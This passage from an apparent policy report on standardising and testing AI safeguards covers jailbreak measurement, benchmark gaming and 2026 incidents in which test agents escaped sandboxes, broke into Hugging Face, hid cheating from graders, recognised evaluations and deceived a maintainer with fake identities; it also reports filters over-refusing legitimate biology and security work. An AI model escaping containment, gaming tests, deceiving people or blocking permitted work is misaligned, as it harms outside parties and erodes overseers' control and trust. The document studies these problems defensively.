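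A process standard stays useful longer because it doesn't depend on a particular test. It can also cover risks that nobody knows how to measure, and it still applies after a company replaces the model that passed last year's test. A good common list would probably need both kinds of requirement, but the process requirements are much more developed.

Some organisations are trying to change that. The Cloud Security Alliance is writing an annex on catastrophic risks that will include evidence requirements and testing criteria for independent assessors, and it plans to do the work from June 2026 to December 2027, according to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance* (2026). In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, Microsoft asks governments to set safety and robustness standards that build on industry practice, and to keep authority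 over the requirements. Large providers rarely ask for binding requirements on their own industry, though a company that helps shape the underlying practices may also find the requirements easier to meet.

### What the AI Security Institute says is missing

On 12 October 2026 the AI Security Institute published its view of the practices and controls that frontier developers most urgently need. It wrote that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk and oversee their most capable systems. So the controls themselves need work, as well as the documents that describe them. Combining existing controls into a single list won't produce a good control for a danger that doesn't have one yet.

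The institute wants to work with developers on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". Starting with best practice makes sense, because a standard written too early might oblige every company to adopt something that doesn't work, but the industry may wait some time for a finished standard. In September the British prime minister committed the country to working towards principles and standards for the most capable systems, and the institute's post is an early step in carrying that out.

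Several existing catalogue entries can apply too late to address the development risks that the post emphasizes. FINOS's review takes place when a company considers deployment, and ETSI's main testing requirement concerns models that developers release to others. A model could cause damage inside the company during training, before either check applied.

NIST, NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency) addressed that stage the same month. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, including monitoring for unexpected activity, protecting the monitors, and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work. The agencies tie the practices to NIST's existing cybersecurity framework and expect new technical solutions to keep changing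 the details. This approach is sensible in a fast-moving field, but it doesn't give companies a measured result to aim for.

### Would one flaw expose everyone?

Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for a situation in which many organisations rely on the same algorithm and so tend to make the same mistakes. The corresponding objection to universal controls has five premises:

1. A common rule will lead companies to use the same control, or nearly the same one.
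2. Copies of a control have the same flaws.
3. An attacker who gets past one copy can get past the others at little extra cost.
4. Without the rule, companies' controls would have had different flaws.
5. The harm from many services failing together is greater than the benefit of improving the weakest ones.

If all five are true, a universal control makes the public less safe.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) gives some theoretical support to the general worry. In its model of firms choosing among job applicants, each firm could do better for itself by using a shared algorithm that was more accurate than its own judgement, yet the firms together could end up with worse hires. Nobody in the model tries to fool the algorithm, so it is little help in estimating how often attacks on safeguards would spread.

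More direct evidence shows that attacks spread even between controls that companies built separately. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues developed attacks on open-weight models and tried them on commercial ones. The attacks succeeded 66% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 but only 2.1% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. In the 2025 tests with weapons requests, one published technique also worked on most attempts across leading models. These results support the third premise but weaken the fourth, because companies that chose their own safeguards still had many flaws in common. The Claude 2 result shows that some differences did exist, and a uniform control could remove them.

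In Yang's measurements of agent safeguards, too, AI judges tended to miss the same actions, while written rules and an AI judge failed almost independently. If companies only choose between similar AI filters, a common rule may reduce variety less than the objection assumes. It would reduce variety more if it also pushed out other kinds of controls.

Whether the fifth premise holds depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose ten services each have a filter, and a particular attack has a 10% chance of getting past each one. If all ten use the same filter, the attack works on all of them or none, so the attacker has a 10% chance of getting past at least one. If the filters fail independently, that chance is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The average number of services that fail is one in both cases.

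Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one service to fail, so variety between services helps that person. Variety helps the defender when the layers are inside one service, because the attacker has to get past all of them. An attacker who plants instructions on a popular web page, however, may want to hijack as many companies' agents as possible. If every company used the same filters, this attack would fail more often, but when it worked it would work everywhere. For this type of harm, a rare failure across the whole industry may well be worse than frequent failures at single companies.

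The calculation assumes that sharing a filter doesn't change its quality. But a filter used by the whole industry would be a more valuable target, so more attackers would study it. It would also attract more testers, and its maker could send one repair to everybody. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger for AI safeguards, so the objection is a serious reason for caution about shared software, but not a decisive argument against it.

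### Fixing the result and leaving the method free

A common reply is that a standard can set the required result and let each company decide how to achieve it. The chat service might then use two classifiers while its competitor uses a probe and strict account checks. This avoids the first premise, at least in theory, and lets a company replace a weak method without waiting for a committee to change the standard.

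This freedom is worth less if companies don't use it. Building a good filter takes expertise and money, so small application providers will often rent one. If most of them choose the same supplier, their filters will have the same flaws, even though the standard doesn't require them to use the same filter. A demanding standard could make this more likely if companies can't meet it with filters they build themselves.

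Companies' safeguards may also become alike because developers prepare for the same test. If every filter has to block the same attacks, developers will concentrate on those and may all neglect the rest. Changing the test regularly and keeping part of it secret would both help. But the safeguards would still share some weaknesses. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that certain harmful requests were easy to get answered whichever safeguard was in place.

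The reply also depends on having a result that testers can measure, and the catalogues show little agreement on one yet. In the meantime, a standard that specifies neither a method nor a result would allow companies to do almost anything. Requiring some kind of filter is crude, but an assessor can at least check for one.

Testers could check directly whether companies' methods really differ. When they get past one provider's filter, they could try the same attack on the others and record how many also fail. A standards body could then see how much variety the industry has, and whether it is shrinking. Providers would have to share working attacks with the testers before repairing the flaws, so they would need good reason to trust whoever held that information.

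## Measuring whether a control works

The catalogue entry for the chat service's filter set two limits. In an adaptive test, at most 1% of attempts may get detailed help with a biological weapon, and the filter may block at most 0.5% of harmless messages. To check these limits, an assessor first has to decide what counts as an attempt, how many to make, who marks the answers and how long to keep trying. These choices can affect whether the filter passes.

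### Counting successful attacks

Suppose testers make 300 attempts on the filter and six succeed. The attack success rate is 6 ÷ 300, or 2%, but another 300 attempts of the same kind might produce three successes or ten. Testers therefore report a confidence interval, a range calculated so that, over many repeated tests, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval works well for rates close to zero. If testers observe a rate p in n attempts, its two ends are

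(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Six successes in 300 give a range of 0.9% to 4.3%. The filter has probably missed its 1% limit, but the test can't quite rule out that it meets it.

Suppose none of the 300 attempts succeeds. If the true success rate is r, the probability of this result is (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when r is 1%. The result therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of attempts approximates this upper limit, so testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

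Attackers can also try again, so a 1% rate per attempt understates the risk from a persistent attacker. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. If the service closed the account after ten attempts, the chance would be about 10%, at least until the attacker opened another account. Real attempts aren't independent, though. Resending a blocked message gains little, but an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts.

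The interval accounts only for sampling error among attacks of the kind the testers used, not for kinds of attack that nobody tried.

### Deciding what counts as a success

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counted attack methods instead of single messages. The researchers, working for the non-profit FAR.AI, tested four leading models in July 2026 on harmful requests in five subjects: biology, chemistry, explosives, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks. A method counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one subject. This is a sensible threshold for finding reliable attacks, but it would exclude a method that worked on 70% of the requests, and somebody who wants only one recipe could succeed with a much less reliable method.

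Marking so many answers required automatic graders. One scored how far an answer complied with the request, another scored whether it was relevant, and a third checked it against a list of harmful details. People also marked 600 answers, and the graders agreed with them 89% of the time. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones, rising to 33% in biology.

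Errors of this size matter little when the threshold is 75%, but they would make the grader unreliable for checking a 1% limit. If the chat service's true rate were 1% and its grader made the same errors, the grader would report about 3%, and three quarters of the successes it reported would be mistakes. For a control this strong, people would have to read every answer the grader flagged and a sample of the others.

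### Blocking legitimate requests

The second limit in the catalogue entry needs a measure of its own:

wrongful block rate = harmless requests blocked ÷ all harmless requests

Even a low rate produces mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1 message in 10,000 to the chat service is harmful. The filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, which is exactly what the catalogue entry allows. A million messages would divide as follows:

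| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | About 5,000 | About 994,900 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of about 5,095 alarms, or about 2%, are right. If each alarm came from a different user and the company closed every flagged account, it would punish about 53 innocent people for each guilty one. Catching all 100 harmful messages would barely raise that share. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.05%, the share of traffic that Anthropic's 2026 classifiers refused, would raise it to about 16%.

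The wrongful block rate also depends on which harmless messages are used in the test. Ordinary chat traffic contains little biology, so a filter could wrongly block very little of it and still be useless to a microbiologist. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. The systems refused a significant share of routine biology tasks, yet frontier models also missed many concealed threats. A request can be worded innocently but come with dangerous biological data, such as a genetic sequence. A filter that judges mainly by wording can therefore miss dangerous requests as well as block harmless ones.

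Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, reports both errors in its FORTRESS benchmark. Each model gets one score for producing potentially harmful content and another for refusing harmless requests. But the leaderboard ranks models by the first score and puts the second in brackets, so a model could rank first by refusing many requests.

### How much work a bypass takes

Once most attacks on a control fail, it is more useful to measure how much work a successful one takes. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures this by the time experts spend. Its testers pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, which in these tests means a method that works across a range of malicious requests. The answers it produces must also be nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

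UK AISI's latest trend figures, from its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, compare two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on biological misuse. Testers broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took them more than seven hours and a new attack, about 40 times as much effort.

That is real progress, but UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so these times measure how long a safeguard delays an expert. The institute argues that delay is valuable because it gives governments and other defenders time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available.

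The progress was also uneven. Basic attacks still worked on some recent systems, and jailbreaks were often much easier to find outside biology. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. UK AISI thinks the effort a developer puts into its defences matters most.

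Seven hours is how long particular experts took with particular tools. Another team might have been faster, and a novice would probably have taken far longer. According to *Updates on AISI's work*, UK AISI introduced an automated technique in February 2026 that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool might need much less expert time, so a figure in hours means little unless the testers also describe their tools and computing budget.

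Timm and colleagues estimated the cost in dollars instead. They built 1,000 attacks by randomly combining 67 known building blocks, and an experienced tester built another 500 from the same blocks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
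| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

The $14,000 figure comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's own summary of the results. It is a statistical lower bound, since nobody found a jailbreak whose cost they could measure. By the shortcut above, if 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The dollar figures also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

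The attacker's skill made a large difference. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of those the experienced tester assembled. A standard that set the number of attempts but let the company choose the attackers would leave out much of what determines the result.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed test takes few resources to run, and anyone with the list of attacks can repeat it and compare the results. But researchers reported in 2025 that most of the defences they examined had passed fixed tests but failed once attackers adapted to them. One likely reason is that a filter trained on familiar attacks may learn to recognise those attacks without getting much better at recognising danger in general.

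A fixed test is therefore more informative when a system fails than when it passes. A filter that lets widely known attacks through is clearly weak, but one that stops them all may still fail against a new one. FAR.AI applies this reasoning in its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, under which models should withstand readily available attacks that other companies' defences already stop. Timm and colleagues describe the standard as a minimum and don't treat a pass as proof of security. They left out methods that repeatedly query a model and adjust to its replies, so the two zeros in the table are weak evidence of how those models would fare against an adaptive attacker.

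Adaptive tests take skilled people a long time, and a low attack success rate may only mean that the testers were tired or unimaginative. The tests can also miss bypasses, as Anthropic learned when someone found one for Fable 5 that thousands of hours of testing had not revealed. Results are also hard to compare between companies, because two teams of testers will rarely be equally good.

One way to save effort is to start with quick tests and bring in experts only if the results are worrying. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, a middle tier with new attack strategies takes one or two weeks, and full expert testing can take several weeks. This approach works well for finding dangerous capabilities, but it's risky for safeguards. A filter that developers had trained on the automated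 attacks would pass the first tier, and the experts who could break it might never test it. UK AISI listed false negatives in the lower tiers as an open question. For the chat service's weapons filter, it would be safer to schedule the adaptive test regardless of the automated results.

### A safeguard evaluation from start to finish

In February 2025, UK AISI published *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which sets out a process that combines these kinds of evidence. It asks developers to state their requirements, describe their safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether all this is sufficient.

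The chat service would begin by turning its usage policy into a requirement that testers can try to show its safeguards fail to meet. The rule "Users may not seek help with biological weapons" would become "The safeguards must prevent users from getting help with biological weapons." UK AISI recommends adding which attackers the company has in mind and what it assumes about them, for example a person with no laboratory training, one paid account and a month to try. If the company leaves this out, it could later dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic.

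Next, the developer lists its safeguards. UK AISI distinguishes safeguards that stop a user from getting harmful output, those that keep dangerous people off the service, and those that keep the first two kinds effective over time. For the chat service, these would include the filter, the account checks and the staff who repair the filter after a new attack. Testers can also use the list to decide which combinations to attack. Testing the filter alone would miss an attacker who uses somebody else's account.

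The company then gathers evidence by running fixed tests, automated attacks and expert attacks on individual safeguards and on the whole service. UK AISI wants outsiders to collect some of this evidence or assess what the company has collected.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) gives more detailed advice on running tests. It is a best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which brings together nine countries and the European Union. It mainly covers tests of what models can do and excludes safeguard testing, but several of its practices also apply to testing safeguards.

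The most useful practice is to develop a test on one set of data and report its result on another. NAAIMES suggests exploring with two to five items, tuning on 70–80% of the items, and saving the remaining 20–30% for a single final run. It calls failing to separate the data one of the most common and serious mistakes. Testers of the chat service could refine an attack on one set of forbidden requests, then measure its success on requests they hadn't used. Otherwise, they might report a high success rate for an attack that worked only on the requests used to develop it.

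NAAIMES also recommends validating automatic graders against human judgements, reporting uncertainty, keeping full logs, and recording the model version, the provider and all relevant settings, including whether safeguards were on. These records matter because two providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. For the chat service, the record should include the filter's threshold, since a test result at one threshold may not hold at another. Testers must also watch for models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

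Expert testers should know how the filter works, see what it blocks and have time to adapt their attacks. When the company repairs a weakness, they should try variations of the same method on the repaired version, because the repair may stop only the exact attack they reported. Agreeing on the number of testing hours beforehand helps, because otherwise the company could end the test after a week in which the testers found few weaknesses.

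Judging whether the evidence is sufficient is harder than collecting it. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues work through this decision for an imaginary developer. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has testers estimate the effort needed to evade the safeguards, then feeds this estimate into an "uplift model", which calculates how much the assistant would still add to the risk. This connects a test result to a decision, which a success rate alone doesn't do. But the answer also depends on how many people would try to evade the safeguards and how persistent they would be, which tests of the safeguards can't measure. For example, a safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to evade might deter nearly everyone who is merely curious but hardly hinder a well-funded group.

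Finally, the company has to repeat the evaluation. *Early lessons* lists changes that could justify new tests, such as a model update, an increase in how much text the model can read, access to web search, or further training for a particular field. It also includes outside events. If somebody discovers a new way around safeguards, earlier results may be out of date even though the company has changed nothing.

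### What shared benchmarks report

A company can do all this and still produce results that nobody can compare with a competitor's. Shared benchmarks address that by giving every system the same test and grading it the same way.

AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is one of the broadest benchmarks. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) presents version 1.0 as the first comprehensive industry-standard benchmark for the risk and reliability of AI products. A group of AI models evaluates each system's answers, and the system receives an overall safety grade and a grade for each type of hazard. According to MLCommons, the main benchmark covers English and French, with Chinese and Hindi in development.

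A separate AILuminate test measures resistance to jailbreaks by how far a system's ordinary safety result falls under attack. This distinguishes systems that answer harmful requests without being attacked from those that answer them only under attack, which a single score would not do. The drop can mislead on its own, because the result of an already unsafe system has less room to fall.

In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, no system received a safety grade of Excellent and three received Very Good. A grade of Very Good means a system did somewhat better than a reference system, so a buyer can't learn from it how often harmful answers get through. The buyer also can't use the grades to choose a supplier, because MLCommons removed the systems' names.

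MLCommons acknowledges other limits in the draft. The test uses only single exchanges in English, and MLCommons says the graders make too many errors for high-stakes decisions. It planned version 1.0 for the first quarter of 2026. It keeps the exact attacks secret to prevent misuse. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* recommends using the results to set targets, make improvements and test again. The draft seems suitable for that, but not yet for deciding who may sell a service.

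FAR.AI's leaderboard is more useful to a buyer in one respect, because it names the models. But it doesn't measure how often they wrongly block ordinary users' requests, so it can't show how much the two strongest models' protection inconveniences those users. No benchmark used across the whole industry yet combines named products, adaptive attacks, several languages and wrongful blocks.

### One pass mark for everyone?

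*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, which the Centre for the Governance of AI published in June 2026, starts from the problem that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. A natural remedy would be to hold every provider to the limits in our catalogue entry, 1% and 0.5%. This would be simple and hard for companies to argue their way around.

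But the same numbers wouldn't suit every product. *BioSecBench-Refusal* argues that a chatbot open to anyone shouldn't face the same standard as a restricted platform for verified life scientists. The scientists' platform has already checked its users, and wrongly blocking them does more damage to research. Applying either product's limit to both would block too much on the scientists' platform or let too much through on the public chatbot.

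One model may need several results. The Centre's report recommends assessing safeguards for each major way a company offers a model, because the safeguards may differ between access levels and platforms. Our chat service adds its own filter and system prompt, so its supplier's score isn't enough to tell how safe the service is. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) notes that people use applications, while much of the research has tested the underlying models. In February 2026, UK AISI reported a consensus that testers should evaluate whole systems, but no settled way to do it.

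A filter may work well in English and badly in Swahili, and UK AISI has warned that attackers can use a language that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. An average over all languages could hide such a weakness. Applying the limit to each language separately would prevent this, but it would require more testing. To show that fewer than about 1% of attempts succeed in each of 20 languages, a service would need 300 attempts per language, or 6,000 in total, all of them unsuccessful. A small company might respond by offering fewer languages.

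A result for one version of a model may not hold for the next. Timm and colleagues found that the number of expert-built universal jailbreaks for biology fell from ten in Grok 4.3 to zero in Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, the newer model had about as many as the old one or more, which an assessor who retested only biology would have missed.

A fixed limit also gives less protection as models improve. If 1% of attempts get through to a model that knows little about pathogens, the attackers gain little. The same 1% could be much more serious with a model that outperforms human experts. The Centre's report therefore recommends stricter requirements as models provide more help with biology. It also sketches "safeguard levels" that combine several kinds of evidence and relate them to different attackers.

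A single pass mark is unlikely to work for every provider, but they could still share a standard. It could fix the definitions of an attempt and a success, the minimum number of attempts, the hours of adaptive testing and the way to report wrongful blocks. It could also include a set of well-known attacks that every service has to withstand, whatever its users or languages. Further limits would vary with the danger and the product. Somebody would have to decide which limits applied to which service, and most companies would have a commercial reason to argue for the easier ones.

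## Keeping the tests secret, valid and contained

A company can get its filter to pass a test by improving the filter or by preparing for that particular test, which is usually cheaper. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) cites repeated findings that AI evaluations are easy to game. Models can also spoil a test, either by behaving differently because they recognise it or, in the case of agents, by acting outside it, as happened in two serious incidents in the summer of 2026.

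### Preparing for the test

Leaked questions can raise a score without any dishonesty. Someone posts the questions online, a developer includes them in its training data, and the model partly memorizes the answers. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect using more than a thousand new problems written in the style of a popular public test. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, though many of the leading models of the time did about as well on both sets. Leaked test requests could raise the score of our chat service's filter in the same way.

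Training on material from the test itself can have a much larger effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users vote for the better of two models' answers. It estimated that training on even a limited amount of Arena data could improve a model's results on similar questions by up to 112%.

They also found that Meta privately tested 27 versions on the Arena before it released Llama 4. A company that does this can publish only its best score. Such selective reporting could be dangerous in a safety test. Suppose a filter is too weak, but each version of it has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of 27 versions passes is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%.

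A held-out test stops developers from training on the questions, because they never see them, but developers can still report their results selectively. A developer that submits many versions and sees every score can even tune its filter to questions it has never read. The tester should therefore limit the number of attempts and publish how many the developer made.

When testers send held-out questions to a model over the internet, the questions reach the developer's servers, where the developer could keep a copy. Testers therefore need to replace the questions regularly. A new set may be easier or harder than the old one, so testers should run several systems on both sets before they compare scores from different years.

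### Letting outsiders check a secret test

Secrecy makes mistakes in a test harder to find. ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that measure whether AI agents can exploit flaws in software. Its creators said that some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 in any of its internal attempts. If all 198 are impossible, a perfect agent would score only 78%, and a reader who couldn't inspect the tasks would blame the agent. An error in a safety test could instead favour the company, because a grader that missed most harmful answers would make every filter look strong.

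A tester can allow some checking without making all the questions public. It can publish its method, a small sample and its grader's error rates, and let a few qualified reviewers see everything. It can also publish a hash of the full set before the test. When it retires and releases the questions, anyone can confirm that they match the hash.

But a tester can never release questions that would help someone build a weapon, so for the most dangerous subjects the public has to rely on the reviewers. That is probably the right compromise for the chat service's weapons filter, as long as neither the service nor its supplier chooses the reviewers.

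### When a model recognises the test

A model may work out that it is being tested even if it has never seen the questions. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models transcripts of both tests and real conversations. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Models have improved greatly since then, so today's best may well do better.

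An agent's surroundings can also give it good reason to suspect a test. In April 2026 UK AISI, which tests AI systems, reported on an agent it had placed in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who a human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

This can make a pass misleading. Suppose an agent performs 1,000 test tasks, recognises 800 of them as tests and behaves perfectly in those. In the other 200, it oversteps its instructions ten times, or 5% of the time. The tester reports a violation rate of 1%, but in ordinary use, where the agent rarely suspects a test, the rate could be close to 5%. The problem is less serious for a filter that only scores text than for the model behind it.

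A model can also behave badly because it thinks its situation isn't real. During a UK AISI cyber test in July 2026, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model targeted people who had nothing to do with the test. To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

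Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This is sensible, since a model that wrongly believes it is in a test can do real damage. It also means that when a model recognises a test, a pass loses more of its value as evidence than a failure does. Tests of dangerous abilities have a similar asymmetry. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a model which completes a task certainly has the ability, so a success establishes a minimum for what the model can do. The model may still be able to do tasks it failed, particularly if it could have recognised the test and held back.

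Nobody has a reliable way to correct a score for a model's awareness that it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the evaluation. Until testers can separate these explanations, better scores are weak evidence that the training worked. Not all newer models have improved, either. In September, UK AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

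### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it didn't intend to release. The agents were supposed to find and exploit software flaws inside a sandbox with no direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work to measure the models' full abilities.

Many agents looked for the solutions instead of solving the tasks. From 8 July they exploited a previously unknown flaw in an internal service to reach the internet. They inferred that the solutions might be on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. They broke into it using exposed login credentials and other flaws. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for the live platform, gained administrator access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four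 private code repositories.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. According to the security vendor Elastic, Hugging Face found that the agents accessed no customer content except challenge solutions in five datasets. That limits the harm to customers, but testers can no longer assume those solutions are secret.

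Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using AI tools that sort through security alerts, but it didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI began to investigate after an alert on 19 July about suspicious activity inside its own systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files OpenAI's agents had stored, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

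OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on duty traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. The responders took the service offline and made repairs. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI's monitoring detected part of the problem, and a rule that such an alert automatically stops the test might have prevented the intrusion.

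Faults in the test probably also contributed. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that the models sometimes tried to alter their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from the automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that graders and monitors see, but such an attempt might succeed if a tester kept the only record where the agent could edit it.

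OpenAI disabled ExploitGym, initially blocked the research sandboxes' outbound network access, and removed the compromised service from that environment. On 25 July it stopped training and running the research model. It is now building several independent layers of protection around its research systems, assuming that an agent may break through any one of them. It also plans to monitor the models' written reasoning more.

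### Safeguards that blocked the defenders

Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the agents had done. Its staff first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

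A text filter can't easily judge this kind of request, because an attack log contains the same commands whether an attacker or an investigator submits it. Raising the filter's threshold would let both through. Checking who is asking is better, but a provider would have to approve security teams in advance, because they can't wait for an identity check during an emergency. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own systems, and adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

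The developer and blogger Simon Willison called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting software security. It is a serious example of a wrongful block, made worse because OpenAI had turned off the corresponding safeguards for the attacking agents. But we can't tell from one incident how often safeguards block defenders or how many attackers they stop.

### The UK institute's cyber test

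In the UK AISI incident, by contrast, the agents didn't have to break out of anything. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, they had to solve a challenge in a simulated computer network, such as finding a protected piece of data. The institute had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers.

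It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents went beyond the task and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press a human maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent people messages and files meant to get them to run malicious code. One agent left public instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. The institute found no evidence that these incidents caused real-world harm, but acknowledged that several came close and that avoiding harm depended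 on people's vigilance.

This activity began on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the institute had no real-time monitoring of the agents' actions.

As at OpenAI, some tasks were faulty. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt made the agent believe it had to go beyond the task to solve the challenge. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. No one had told the agents not to use the internet in this way or not to deceive people, either.

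### The institute's new precautions

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that it had made the three changes it promised in August, and that it could now resume most testing:

1. **Tighter control of internet access.** The institute's plan was to build detailed network controls into its simulated networks and to require staff to justify internet access, which had been standard in its cyber tests.
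2. **Monitoring during the test.** A system built for the purpose should watch each run and be able to flag or block actions outside its scope as they happen.
3. **Safer test design.** Designers should assume that a capable model may try to exceed its task, and limit in advance what it could do. They should also check that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it in the intended way.

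The third change addresses one likely cause of the behaviour, while the first two limit the damage if it happens anyway. Both kinds of change are necessary. UK AISI (2026) wrote later in October that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

A rule about internet access also has to work in practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of these incidents, which dated from January. The company found it in August, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Monitoring during the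 test might have revealed the mistake months earlier.

Testers could also leave more of the ordinary safeguards on. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell by more than 99% when they ran with the system prompt and software from its coding product. But *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. That warning is justified even if OpenAI's figure holds up, because some agents will still overstep in a test with thousands of runs, and in July one agent's discovery was soon available to others. The guidance also recommends short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown.

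Containment can make a test less informative. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to probe their sandbox the longer they worked, and UK AISI has found that giving agents more computing power changes their measured ability. Cutting runs short or removing internet access therefore makes a test safer, but testers may then underestimate what the model could do for an attacker with internet access and time for longer runs.

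## Protecting controls on the provider's own systems

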